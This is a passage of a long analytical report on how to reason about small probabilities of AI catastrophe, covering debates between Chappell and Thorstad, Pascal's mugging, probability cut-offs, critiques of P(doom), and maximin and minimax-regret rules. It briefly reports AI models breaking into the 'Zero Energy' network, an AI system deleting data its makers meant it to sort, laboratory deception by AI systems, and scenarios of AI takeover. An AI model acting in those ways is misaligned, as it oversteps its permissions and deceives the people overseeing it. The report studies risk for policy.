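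An average like this depends mostly on the highest estimate. If three methods give 0.001%, 0.1% and 5%, and a person trusts them equally, the average is 1.7%, almost all of it from the 5%. The arithmetic is correct, but anyone can raise the average by adding another pessimistic method, so there should be a good reason to include each one.

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), Chappell turns the arithmetic into a general rule. If a model that deserves 99% credence implies that little is at stake, and one that deserves 1% implies that the stakes are enormous, then the stakes are high in expectation. He allows one exception, when another possibility reverses the stakes and cancels them out. When a commenter asked whether he meant the rule literally, Chappell replied that the 1% chance counts as a high stake "as far as it goes", but that other high stakes could outweigh it. Under this rule,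 then, a 99% chance of safety does not settle the matter, but we still have to consider the other possibilities before deciding what to do.

In January 2026 Chappell gave a version specifically about AI. The argument in *The basic argument for AI safety* has four premises.

1. Superintelligence is only a matter of time, and we should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would survive it for long.
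3. Even if AI improves slowly, it could credibly disempower humanity bit by bit.
4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment, which call for urgent investigation and precautionary measures.

Chappell concludes that AI risk calls for such investigation and precaution now. He says a technology we can't be confident of surviving counts as a credible near-term risk if it has a 1% chance of arriving within a decade.

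This argument is shorter than the one at the start of this report because it includes no premise about how credence should be spread over levels of strength. It relies instead on its second premise to establish how large the risk is, and that premise is vague about how much confidence we lack. Someone who gives superintelligence a 1% chance of arriving, and is 90% confident that humanity would survive it, should put the total risk at 0.1%, or 8.2 million expected deaths. Someone who is 99.9% confident should put it at 0.001%, or 82,000 expected deaths. Both might say that they "can't be confident", but they should probably support very different precautions.

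The third premise makes the argument depend less on how strong AI systems are because, as Vredenburgh argued, systems too weak to overpower anyone might still do permanent damage together. But the premise needs its own evidence, and Chappell asserts in his post that the danger is credible but doesn't argue for this.

### The first premise and the use of safety work

Most of the objections in the comments on *The basic argument for AI safety* concern timing. An AI researcher who posts as fergusq argued that the chance of superintelligence arriving in any particular decade is far below 1%. In fergusq's view, recent progress doesn't change this much, because today's language models can't recognise which abilities they lack and then learn them efficiently. Fergusq also pointed out that Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated hopes for computing machines in 1843, when computing seemed to be advancing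 quickly. The first general-purpose digital computer was still a century away.

Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade of surprising progress, when a fair number of experts think it could be close, than in a decade picked at random. Lovelace could have been 99% sure that computing was about to hit an obstacle and still have allowed a 1% chance that it wasn't. Another commenter, David Mathers, started with a 25% chance of human-level AI within a century, which is 2.5% per decade if spread evenly. Mathers then cut that to a fifth to allow for doubts about the next ten years, and still thought the remaining 0.5% was worth worrying about.

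Fergusq's objection has also become harder to defend since January 2026. The models that broke into the Zero Energy network built the tools they lacked. This doesn't prove that the same methods will lead to superintelligence, but someone who puts the chance well below 1% has to be more than 99% sure that they won't.

Yarrow Bouchard objected that nobody can test such forecasts, because someone who gives a 2% chance of superintelligence within a decade can still claim to have been right if it doesn't come. That is true, but it applies at least as much to someone who says 0.002%. It is a reason to be less confident in all small probabilities, including the reassuring ones.

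Vasco Grilo, also in the comments, guessed that the risk of extinction over the next ten years is one in ten million, and knew of no evidence-based quantitative modelling that suggested otherwise. Grilo supports some precaution but doesn't think more is urgent. Under the formula from *Probing the Improbable*, if there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind this guess is flawed, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the total risk is about one in 10,000, a thousand times Grilo's guess. Grilo could reject either number, but would need more than an absence of models to justify it.

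Fergusq made a different objection, which applies even if the 1% is right. Fergusq argued that nobody can do safety research on a technology that doesn't exist, and that governments can't regulate it except by banning AI research altogether. If safety work achieved nothing, no level of risk would justify paying for it. But we would have to be very confident that it achieves nothing before the expected benefit disappeared. Suppose the total risk is 0.1%, and there is a 10% chance that a research programme would remove a hundredth of it. The programme lowers the risk by one in a million on average, which saves 8,200 lives in expectation.

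That doesn't settle whether it is the best use of the money. Mathers defended taking the risk seriously but donates to animal welfare, and thinks only that society as a whole should spend something on AI risk. Chappell concludes that precaution is warranted without saying who should pay for it or how much, so the two views are compatible.

### Rival scenarios

Thorstad had replied to Chappell's general rule in December 2025 in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog, Reflective Altruism. His main target is longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority because so many people could live in it. Many longtermists rely on the "time of perils" hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If the risk instead stayed at 10% per century, humanity could expect to last only about ten more centuries, so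 it would gain much less by surviving one catastrophe.

Thorstad had argued in an earlier paper that the hypothesis was probably false. Chappell answered that this isn't enough to exclude it from a calculation of expected value. Thorstad calls this kind of answer the "nontrivial probability gambit". He says people who lack good evidence for an implausible claim assign it a probability such as 1% anyway, and the stakes are so large that the claim still weighs heavily in the calculation.

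Thorstad's first complaint is that we can keep naming high-stakes possibilities without end. In the 17th century Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance that God exists makes it worth trying to believe, because the reward is infinite. The many gods objection to Pascal's Wager is that a different god might punish believers and reward everyone else. Thorstad thinks we can do the same with longtermist scenarios, and imagines a future dictator called Carol who tortures every living being for a very long time. Naming a kinder dictator in return would not settle anything. We can only do that by arguing about which scenarios are more plausible, and for that we need evidence.

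Chappell replied that he had already made an exception for reversed stakes, and that Carol is far less credible than a time of perils. Mathers argued that she is less credible because the risk could fall in many ways, while her dictatorship is a very specific story. Mathers added that people generally want to avoid extinction, so they are likely to work towards lower risk, while hardly anyone wants what Carol wants.

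These are good answers about Carol, but another commenter, TFD, noticed that giving them means conceding Thorstad's main point. Once Chappell has to compare the time of perils with rival hypotheses, he is adding up the whole range of outcomes, and one high-stakes scenario is no longer enough to settle the question.

We also can't assume that the rivals always cancel. Ord and colleagues use cancelling to explain why their argument doesn't forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any mechanism by which a dropped pencil could end the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to end it. But when there is a known mechanism on only one side, the chances no longer balance. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, says it would be suspiciously convenient if the chances of infinite value cancelled exactly in every case.

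Some rivals are much more serious than Carol. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, observes that preventing extinction makes a long happy future more likely, but also a long miserable one. For AI, a serious rival is that delay could leave people exposed to dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence would have removed. Large asteroid impacts are too rare to matter much here, since Ord and colleagues cite a yearly probability of about one in a billion. But Ord has elsewhere put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI. If a safe superintelligence would prevent most such pandemics, the risk of one during a long delay could offset a good part of the delay's benefit. This is a much stronger objection to a long pause than to safety research.

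### Detailed claims and repeated small probabilities

Thorstad's second complaint is that most strong claims about the future must have tiny probabilities, because only one of these competing claims can be true. He takes the version of the time of perils hypothesis that supports very high estimates of value and breaks it into parts.

- Existential risk is startlingly high now, perhaps 10–20% this century.
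- It will drop sharply within a few centuries.
- The drop will be by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000.
- The risk will then stay low, without exception, for a million or even a billion years.

Thorstad says it isn't obvious that all of this together deserves a probability close to 1%, or even one in 100,000. If four independent parts each have a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 0.8%. At 10% each, it is one in 10,000. Modest doubts about each part can therefore bring the total below 1%.

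Chappell answers that even before they look at the evidence, reasonable people disagree about what is implausible, and that Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default and require everyone else to argue against it. Chappell finds some of Thorstad's views extreme, including, as he reads Thorstad, the assumption that people couldn't possibly settle other star systems within 2,000 years.

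Chappell and Thorstad are each right about a different kind of claim. A detailed story about the next billion years should get a low probability unless there is strong evidence for it. But "AI causes a catastrophe this century" is a broad claim that covers every way this could happen, so the same reasoning doesn't apply. The principle of indifference can't show that the broad claim's probability is tiny either, because, as shown earlier, it gives different answers for different ways of dividing up the future.

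Toby Crisford, a commenter on *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, asked whether both sides might be overconfident. He argued that anyone who gives a 10% chance to a vast future must think that extinction in some distant century, if people get that far, is almost impossible. He later withdrew the objection because he realised that the expected length of the future still grows without limit even if extinction risk falls only in inverse proportion to the number of centuries that have passed.

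That is true, but it may grow extremely slowly. Suppose the risk is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The chance of surviving N centuries is then 1/(N + 1), and adding these chances over ten million centuries gives humanity an expected survival of only about 16 centuries. For the future to be astronomically valuable, the risks must therefore be lower than these or the population must grow very quickly, and each is a further claim that needs support.

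Thorstad's third objection is to repeated use of the gambit. A longtermist might answer doubts about the time of perils by giving it a 1% chance, then do the same for the size of the future population, the danger from AI, the usefulness of safety work, the right decision theory and the right moral theory. If these six claims are independent and each has a 1% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is one in a trillion. Thorstad writes that the gambit "is a very expensive card to play", and that repeating it enough times would undermine even the most optimistic estimates.

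Chappell replied that his post used 1% as an illustration and was meant to warn against what he now calls the "best model fallacy": choosing the most likely model and calculating expected value as if it were certain to be true. Thorstad answered that academic readers already understand how uncertainty works, and that he lets them choose their own probabilities.

Chappell has the better case on the narrow question. Thorstad's paper moved from the claim that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false" to a conclusion about whether reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important. A reader could easily miss that, in an expected-value calculation, this conclusion follows only if the hypothesis is *extremely* improbable. On the wider question, Thorstad is right that the 1% needs evidence, which Chappell doesn't deny but his rule can't provide.

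Multiplying the probabilities is also fair only if the argument needs all six claims and they are independent. If any one claim would be enough, and each has an independent 1% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is almost 6%.

### Pascal's mugging and cut-offs

The more serious worry about Chappell's rule is that it may lead to fanaticism, which was also Lin's worry. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a closely related view "recklessness". On this view, however good a guaranteed prize is and however small a probability is, some larger prize at that probability would be better.

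Pascal's mugging shows why this seems wrong. The philosopher Petra Kosonen describes it in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. A stranger offers to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the seventh dimension in return for a little money. If you think there is a one in a trillion chance that the stranger is telling the truth, the offer is worth a million happy days in expectation, or more than 2,700 years. If you still refuse, the stranger can raise the offer.

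Lowering your credence as the promise gets bigger may not be enough to stop this. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that a promise can grow much faster than its description. In Donald Knuth's notation, "3^^3" takes four characters and means 7,625,597,484,987, and adding one more "^" gives a number far too large to write out. If you judge a claim's probability by how simple it is to state, the mugger can always promise enough to outweigh your doubt.

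Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, suggest a "many muggers" reply modelled on the many gods objection. Chappell gives muggers a vanishingly low credence. This is reasonable, but it raises an awkward question for anyone who uses model uncertainty, because the argument that the mugger is lying might also be flawed. The answer again has to come from P(X | not A). If the argument against the mugger fails, you still have a stranger who has shown no sign of magical powers, whereas if the argument against AI risk fails, you have machines that keep getting more capable and many experts who are worried about them.

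A more drastic solution is to ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, as the philosopher Bradley Monton defends doing in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). In his post, Thorstad calls this paper "a recent defense of fanaticism", but it argues against fanaticism. Monton says in the abstract that people who maximise expected utility can needlessly end up "poor and on death's door", and that we should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake. Thorstad's mistake doesn't weaken his argument, because he reports Monton's cut-off correctly and uses it as an example of what an opponent of fanaticism might accept.

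Kosonen also gives cut-offs proposed by Buffon and Condorcet, and Thorstad adds one from Borel. The last column of this table shows the expected number of deaths among living people from an extinction risk exactly at each cut-off.

| Proposed by | Ignore probabilities below | Expected deaths at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | 57,000 |
| Borel | 1 in a million | 8,200 |
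| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | 0.000004 |

Buffon chose his cut-off because it was the probability that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk that reasonable men ignore. But a government with a million such citizens should expect about 100 of them to die today, and it would be strange to plan as though none would. A cut-off that suits one person's daily life may be far too high for decisions about everyone.

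Whether a cut-off ignores a risk can also depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. A 10% risk of catastrophe over a century is about one in nine million for any particular hour, so someone who applied Borel's cut-off hour by hour would ignore the whole danger. Kosonen calls this mad, but says it is hard to see how the simplest kind of cut-off avoids it. The same rule treats a ticket with a tiny chance of a prize as no better than no ticket. Another version avoids both problems by ignoring only the very best and very worst outcomes, but a trader could make its followers pay for something they could have kept for free. Cibinel presses the first problem in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023), pointing out that some lotteries consist entirely of improbable outcomes that nobody should ignore.

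Giving up cut-offs is also uncomfortable. Suppose someone offers to swap a guaranteed prize for a 99% chance of a vastly bigger one, then keeps offering the same kind of trade. Each trade looks attractive, but after about 2,750 of them the chance of winning anything is one in a trillion. Beckstead and Thomas call it timidity to refuse such trades at some point, however much bigger the next prize is. People who don't want to be reckless must either be timid somewhere or give up the idea that if each option is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first.

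Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a more modest reason for ignoring some tiny probabilities, which is that evidence often can't settle what they are. This seems the most useful approach for AI. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a one in a trillion chance from one in a quadrillion, so a decision that depends on the difference is guesswork. Evidence about AI can move a sensible person's estimate between 0.1% and 5%, even if it can't establish an exact number.

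The usual estimates of AI risk are far above all the cut-offs in the table. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses the comparison with Pascal's mugging because people who warn about AI claim probabilities that are far from tiny. But the chance that one donor's gift prevents a catastrophe may fall below a cut-off even if the chance of the catastrophe doesn't. Kosonen considers this the best of the arguments from small probabilities. She replies that ignoring such chances leads to disaster when many people have to act together. If a million asteroid defences each have a one in a million chance of working, together they have about a 63% chance of saving the Earth, but people who ignore chances that small would launch none of them.

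Greaves and MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, make a related comparison with everyday safety. Driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a seat belt. They suggest that spending $1 billion carefully on AI safety would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe. Because wearing a seat belt takes almost no sacrifice, the comparison supports undemanding precautions but is little help in deciding whether to make large sacrifices.

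### Living people and future people

Most of Thorstad's objections apply to an argument about the far future, and the case for precaution against AI doesn't have to rely on that argument. A one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people alive today means 8,000 expected deaths. When Ord and colleagues assessed the risk from colliders, they similarly counted only the 6.5 billion people then alive, although they thought the loss of all future generations might well be worse.

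The two versions give very different results when an argument needs several independent claims, each with a probability of 1%, as the table shows. The last column uses 10⁵² future people, a figure from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that one of Thorstad's opponents relies on.

| Claims needed | Combined probability | Living people lost in expectation | Future people lost in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
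| 1 | 1% | 82 million | 10⁵⁰ |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | 10⁴⁸ |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 8,200 | 10⁴⁶ |
| 6 | 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | 10⁴⁰ |

With 10⁵² people at stake, the number left after even six such claims outweighs every other concern. Results like this make people suspect fanaticism. Anyone who accepts both the figure and the rule can hardly imagine evidence that would change the decision.

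When the argument for precaution counts only living people, evidence can change its conclusion. At most 8.2 billion lives can be lost, so Pascal's mugger can't keep raising the stakes, and a probability below one in 8.2 billion amounts to less than one expected death. The argument would fail if it depended on six claims that each had a 1% chance of being true, but it depends on only three: that somebody will build a superintelligence, that the superintelligence will cause a catastrophe, and that a precaution will make the catastrophe less likely. It doesn't require a time of perils, a population spread across the stars or any view about the next million years.

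The narrower version also supports a weaker conclusion. A longtermist can argue that reducing existential risk matters more than almost anything else, but someone who counts only living people has to compare it with vaccines, clean water and other ways to save lives. By Greaves and MacAskill's figure, $1 billion of AI safety work would save at least 82,000 living people in expectation, or one for about every $12,000. That would be a good use of public money in a rich country, but it isn't a reason to abandon other causes.

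Thorstad also objects to this version. He finds it implausible and poorly supported that AI poses a significant near-term existential risk that people can do something about. He may be right that the published arguments for a 10% risk are weak, but that doesn't show that the risk is far below one in a million, which he would have to show to dismiss the expected deaths of living people.

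## Narayanan and Kapoor's objection and rules that need no exact probabilities

Chappell and Thorstad disagree about which small probability to give an AI catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also predicted that AI would not far surpass skilled human forecasters, think governments shouldn't base policy on any such probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. They say everyone would ask for evidence, and complain that people forget to do so when the probability concerns AI.

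Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly about legitimacy. A ban on releasing AI models is binding, unlike a tip on a horse race, which anyone can ignore. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government that restricts AI owes the public an explanation of the numbers behind its decision. They don't object to forecasts made for research or to help companies make their own choices.

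### Past cases, theories and judgment

Most estimates of risk come from counting past cases. An insurer looks up how often similar drivers have crashed, and the answer is good enough for setting prices even if a different set of records would change it by 20%. For human extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say we can learn nothing from these comparisons about whether somebody will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. This is too strong, because accidents like Castle Bravo show that experts can badly misjudge a new technology, but it is hard to see how anyone could turn that into a percentage.

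A good theory can take the place of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Researchers can then use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Theories about AI are much weaker. A common one is that human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that were right, we couldn't infer from it whether people could control such an AI.

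Without records or a theory, forecasters fall back on judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think the best attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of late 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, though few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' written reasons were the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, or might look for resources in space and leave us alone.

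The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* similarly argues that although researchers have seen AI systems behave deceptively in the laboratory, they have no model for turning such findings into a 15% chance of extinction. Epidemiologists, by contrast, could check their COVID models against actual deaths.

A good record of predicting elections doesn't show that a forecaster can be trusted to predict alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor add that it's also hard to tell from a record whether a forecaster overstates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, and so would overstate a one in a million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Under the logarithmic rule, a common way of scoring forecasts, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the better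 one had a 95% chance of scoring higher.

The test is harder in the example than it has to be, because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would differ only where the true probability was below 1%, and luck on the other questions would cancel out. By a rough calculation, they would then need about 100,000 questions, including about 1,000 on events that rare. An AI forecaster that answers hundreds of questions a week could answer those 1,000 in a few months. This test would reveal a forecaster who habitually rounds up to 1%, but it wouldn't show that anyone can forecast extinction.

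Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule may also raise estimates, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They argue that someone with a wide range of estimates therefore does best to report the high end. More precisely, they say in a footnote, the rule rewards people for reporting the mean of their range, although the median might be closer to what they believe. But an expected-value calculation needs the mean, as the problem with Bates's 1.6% showed, so reporting it does not bias the argument for precaution.

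Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why the risk estimates might be too low, on the grounds that people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for a debate about laws, but it doesn't affect how large the risk is.

### Regulating without a reliable number

In the Lawfare article *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, law professor Tokson (2024) replies that governments often act on risks they can only guess at, such as climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. He accepts that AI is more uncertain than any of these, but thinks only the most radical libertarian would wait for precise figures before addressing a catastrophic risk. He also points out that if governments could not rely on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, a great many existing laws would be invalid.

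Tokson also rejects the claim that history is no guide. He divides the extinction scenario into parts and looks for precedents for each. Machines already surpass humans at chess and many other narrow tasks. AI systems have already done things their makers didn't intend, such as one that was meant to sort data quickly but deleted it all. Since humans came to dominate the Earth, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. One can then multiply estimates for the parts, as Carlsmith did.

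His point about regulation is the better of the two. Governments could not respond to anything new if they could act only on well-founded percentages. The precedents show that each part is possible, but small disagreements about the probability of each part still compound into large ones about the total, as they did for the characters invented by Cappelen and colleagues. Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equally bad. The median estimate among AI experts in the tournament was 3%, so the estimates seem to depend on which experts people ask and how they word the question.

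In a comment on the 2024 essay, Aryeh Englander pointed out that uncertainty also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. They say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about whether a restriction would raise or lower it. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and Englander asks that these policies also help if the risk is high.

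Another commenter argued that the total risk is the wrong number for choosing a policy. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, the overall chance of extinction might be low because people would probably deflect it, but they would still need to deflect it. With an asteroid, we can at least ask what would happen if everyone did nothing. It is unclear what doing nothing about AI would mean, because AI companies already work on reliability and control to give customers products that follow instructions. This is a good reason to estimate how much a particular measure would change the risk, as Gowers did when he assumed a fall of 0.1 percentage points.

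In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defended assigning probabilities to such events, both in general and for policy.

### What a single number leaves out

By the autumn of 2026, estimates of "P(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, had become common in public debate. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) asks what these estimates are for, and observes that people also use predictions to make conversation, attract attention or build a reputation. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

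Harford's best example is a maker of mainframe computers whose planners had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been accurate, but it didn't cover whether people would want mainframes or laptops and games consoles. An estimate of a 10% risk of catastrophe leaves out just as much. The catastrophe might come from a sudden takeover or from gradual harm of the kind Vredenburgh describes, and a government would prepare for these in different ways. The argument for precaution partly escapes this criticism because it considers strength and conditional risk separately before combining them, but anyone who repeats only the total loses that information.

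He sees some promise in a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. In it, AI forecasters predict disasters of many sizes, starting at the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can check the predictions about smaller disasters, and may learn something about larger ones from the results. The AI forecasters gave less than a 0.5% chance that AI would kill a tenth of the world's population by 2030, and less than 5% by 2050. The project's method resembles the one used for asteroids, but asteroids of all sizes obey the same physics, whereas a thousand deaths from bad medical advice would reveal very little about the risk of a takeover.

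Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, sees the same "illusory objectivity" in forecasts of doom as in the 1970s computer models that predicted environmental collapse from overpopulation. Yudkowsky, who is among those most worried about AI, has also distanced himself from the habit of putting a single number on the risk of doom. In an exchange quoted in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he said that a post of his that some people blame for the habit was about improving the odds of survival and never tried to give an absolute figure.

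### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor ask governments to adopt policies that would remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. They favour resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. They call many of the measures they list "no regret" policies, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and funding for research on risks.

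Most of these are precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the calculation behind the argument for precaution but accept its conclusion that people should take some precautions now.

Some of their other proposals are riskier. They want competition between AI developers and open release of powerful models, which would stop a few companies from gaining too much power and give defenders better tools. They admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. That advice makes sense only if an uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely enough, which is a judgment about probability even without an exact number.

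Their latest statement, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026, says that precaution is sometimes right but needs a stronger justification when a government acts on harms that nobody has demonstrated, restricts people who aren't responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Kapoor and Narayanan are especially doubtful about limiting who can have powerful AI. They argue that freely available models would soon catch up, and that one cheaper training method could make the restrictions ineffective. They point out that people responded to the first internet worms by paying for reports of software flaws, improving browsers and installing updates faster, not by restricting access to computers. They suggest defending against AI-assisted bioweapons in a similar way, for example by screening orders for synthetic biology.

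All of these defences grew out of attacks that society survived and learned from, but nobody can adapt after an extinction. Resilience can still prevent some catastrophes, because an AI that tries to steal money or make a pathogen would face the same defences as a human criminal. Those defences should help a great deal against a weak or modest superintelligence, but they are less reassuring against a strong one, because two AI models have already broken into the Zero Energy network, though nobody was defending it.

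### Knightian uncertainty and three rules

One way to choose without exact probabilities is to prefer policies that hold up under different assumptions. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers when regulators should do this. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, exists when people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign them probabilities. It is narrower than deep uncertainty, which also covers cases where people can't list the outcomes.

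Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman argued that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Sunstein answers that anyone could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs may still face risks whose true odds they can't know. Similarly, a government that funds some safety research reveals something about its attitude to AI, but this doesn't show that it has good evidence for any particular probability.

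Sunstein thinks complete uncertainty is rare, and that regulators can usually name at least a range. He calls this bounded uncertainty. That idea seems to fit AI better, since someone who can't choose between 1% and 20% may still be confident that the risk is well above one in a billion.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, define the main rules for choosing under uncertainty. Their paper is mostly about missing data, and they doubt that current AI methods will handle it better than humans do, but the definitions apply to any decision. Let w(c, s) be the value of choosing action c when the true state of the world is s.

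- **Expected value:** choose the action with the highest probability-weighted average of w(c, s).
- **Maximin:** find the lowest value that each action could have, and choose the action whose lowest value is highest. In symbols, this is max over c of [min over s of w(c, s)].
- **Minimax regret:** an action's regret in a given state is the value of the best action in that state minus the value of the action chosen. Find each action's largest regret, and choose the action whose largest regret is smallest.

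Maximin and minimax regret don't use probabilities. According to Dominitz and Manski, researchers nearly all agree that people should discard dominated actions, but they don't agree on how to choose among the rest. An action is dominated if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A "no regret" policy would make doing nothing a dominated action, but only if the policy's other benefits covered its cost even when AI turned out to be harmless.

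### An invented choice between proceeding and precaution

Suppose a government must either let AI development proceed or take a strong precaution. The payoffs in the table are invented, and a "hostile" AI is one whose goals conflict with ours.

| Choice | AI is weak | AI is strong and hostile | AI is strong and beneficial | Worst payoff | Largest regret in the first two cases | Largest regret in all three cases |
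|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | −100 | 100 | −100 | 80 | 80 |
| Precaution | 7 | −20 | 10 | −20 | 3 | 90 |

If we leave out the beneficial case for now and let p be the probability that AI is strong and hostile, the expected value of proceeding is 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. The expected value of precaution is 7(1 − p) − 20p, or 7 − 27p. Precaution is better when p is above 3/83, or about 3.6%.

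This comparison doesn't settle the choice for someone whose range for p runs from 1% to 20%. At 1%, proceeding is worth 8.9 and precaution 6.7, but at 20%, proceeding is worth −12 and precaution 1.6. The range of 0.25% to 12% from the tournament's AI experts also includes the break-even point of 3.6%.

A measure that gives up less can be justified by a much smaller probability. Suppose it gives up only 0.02 if AI is weak and improves the hostile outcome from −100 to −90. It is then worth taking if p is above 0.2%. If we treat estimates of extinction as rough estimates of p, the AI experts' whole range is above that, and so is the superforecasters' median. The unreliability of the numbers is therefore a much better objection to a ban than to a modest research programme. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even calculation when regulators know a range but not the probabilities inside it.

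Maximin and minimax regret, the two rules that need no probabilities, both favor the strong precaution. Maximin favors it because its worst outcome is −20, compared with −100 for proceeding. Minimax regret favors it because a government that takes the precaution can regret at most the 3 it gives up if AI is weak, while one that proceeds can regret 80.

### Lost benefits

The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made most sense when three conditions all hold: people can't rely on any probabilities, they care little about what they could gain above the safe minimum, and the other options could have outcomes they can hardly accept. Sunstein discusses a version of the precautionary principle that Stephen Gardiner built on these conditions. In Gardiner's example, a person chooses between an option that ends in either $100 or being shot and one that ends in either $50 or a slap on the wrist.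 If the odds are unknown, few people would risk being shot for an extra $50. Tokson also recommends maximin for AI.

The first two columns of the table resemble Gardiner's example, since precaution means giving up 3 to avoid a loss of 80. But Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst case can also eliminate great benefits or even "miracles", and says regulators should consider the best case too. In the strong and beneficial case, proceeding yields 100 and precaution yields 10, so precaution has a regret of 90. This exceeds the regret of 80 from proceeding in the hostile case, so proceeding is now the choice under minimax regret.

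Maximin still selects precaution because the worst payoffs haven't changed, and it would do so even if the payoff in the beneficial case were a million. It would even select a precaution with a payoff of −99 in every case, because −99 is better than −100. Sunstein's warning is right about maximin, which allows a precaution to sacrifice anything as long as the result is slightly better than the worst case. He rejects the common complaint that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, because that complaint presupposes known probabilities. But a person can see without probabilities that a guaranteed −99 is a bad choice.

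Maximin can also fail to give an answer. If a pause might let a more reckless developer take the lead, precaution could also end in −100, so the worst cases would be equal. Sunstein also mentions that removing one uncertain risk may create another.

Expected value counts lost benefits, but they don't settle the decision alone. If h is the probability of the hostile case and b that of the beneficial one, precaution is better when 83h is greater than 3 + 87b. With b at 5%, h must be above about 8.9%. If the beneficial case is at least as likely as the hostile one, proceeding is always better. Someone who worries about strong AI therefore needs a reason to think that hostility is more likely than benefit, or that the harm would be larger than the value in the table.

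Minimax regret seems more sensible than maximin here, but its result depends on the small difference between regrets of 90 and 80. If precaution only delayed the benefits, so that its payoff in the beneficial case was 30, its largest regret would be 70 and minimax regret would favor precaution. The same would be true if the payoff in the hostile case were −120 instead of −100. People who can't agree on probabilities may find it just as hard to agree on these payoffs, and economists' estimates of the monetary value of AI's benefits also vary widely.

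Dominitz and Manski point out that the chosen action can also change markedly depending on which possible cases people include, and here adding one column to the table reversed it. A far-fetched case with a tiny probability and moderate stakes hardly affects an expected-value calculation, but minimax regret gives it as much weight as any other case, so adding Thorstad's imaginary dictator Carol to the table could change the result. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic would exclude her, but as Sunstein notes, calling a threat unrealistic already involves some judgment of its probability.

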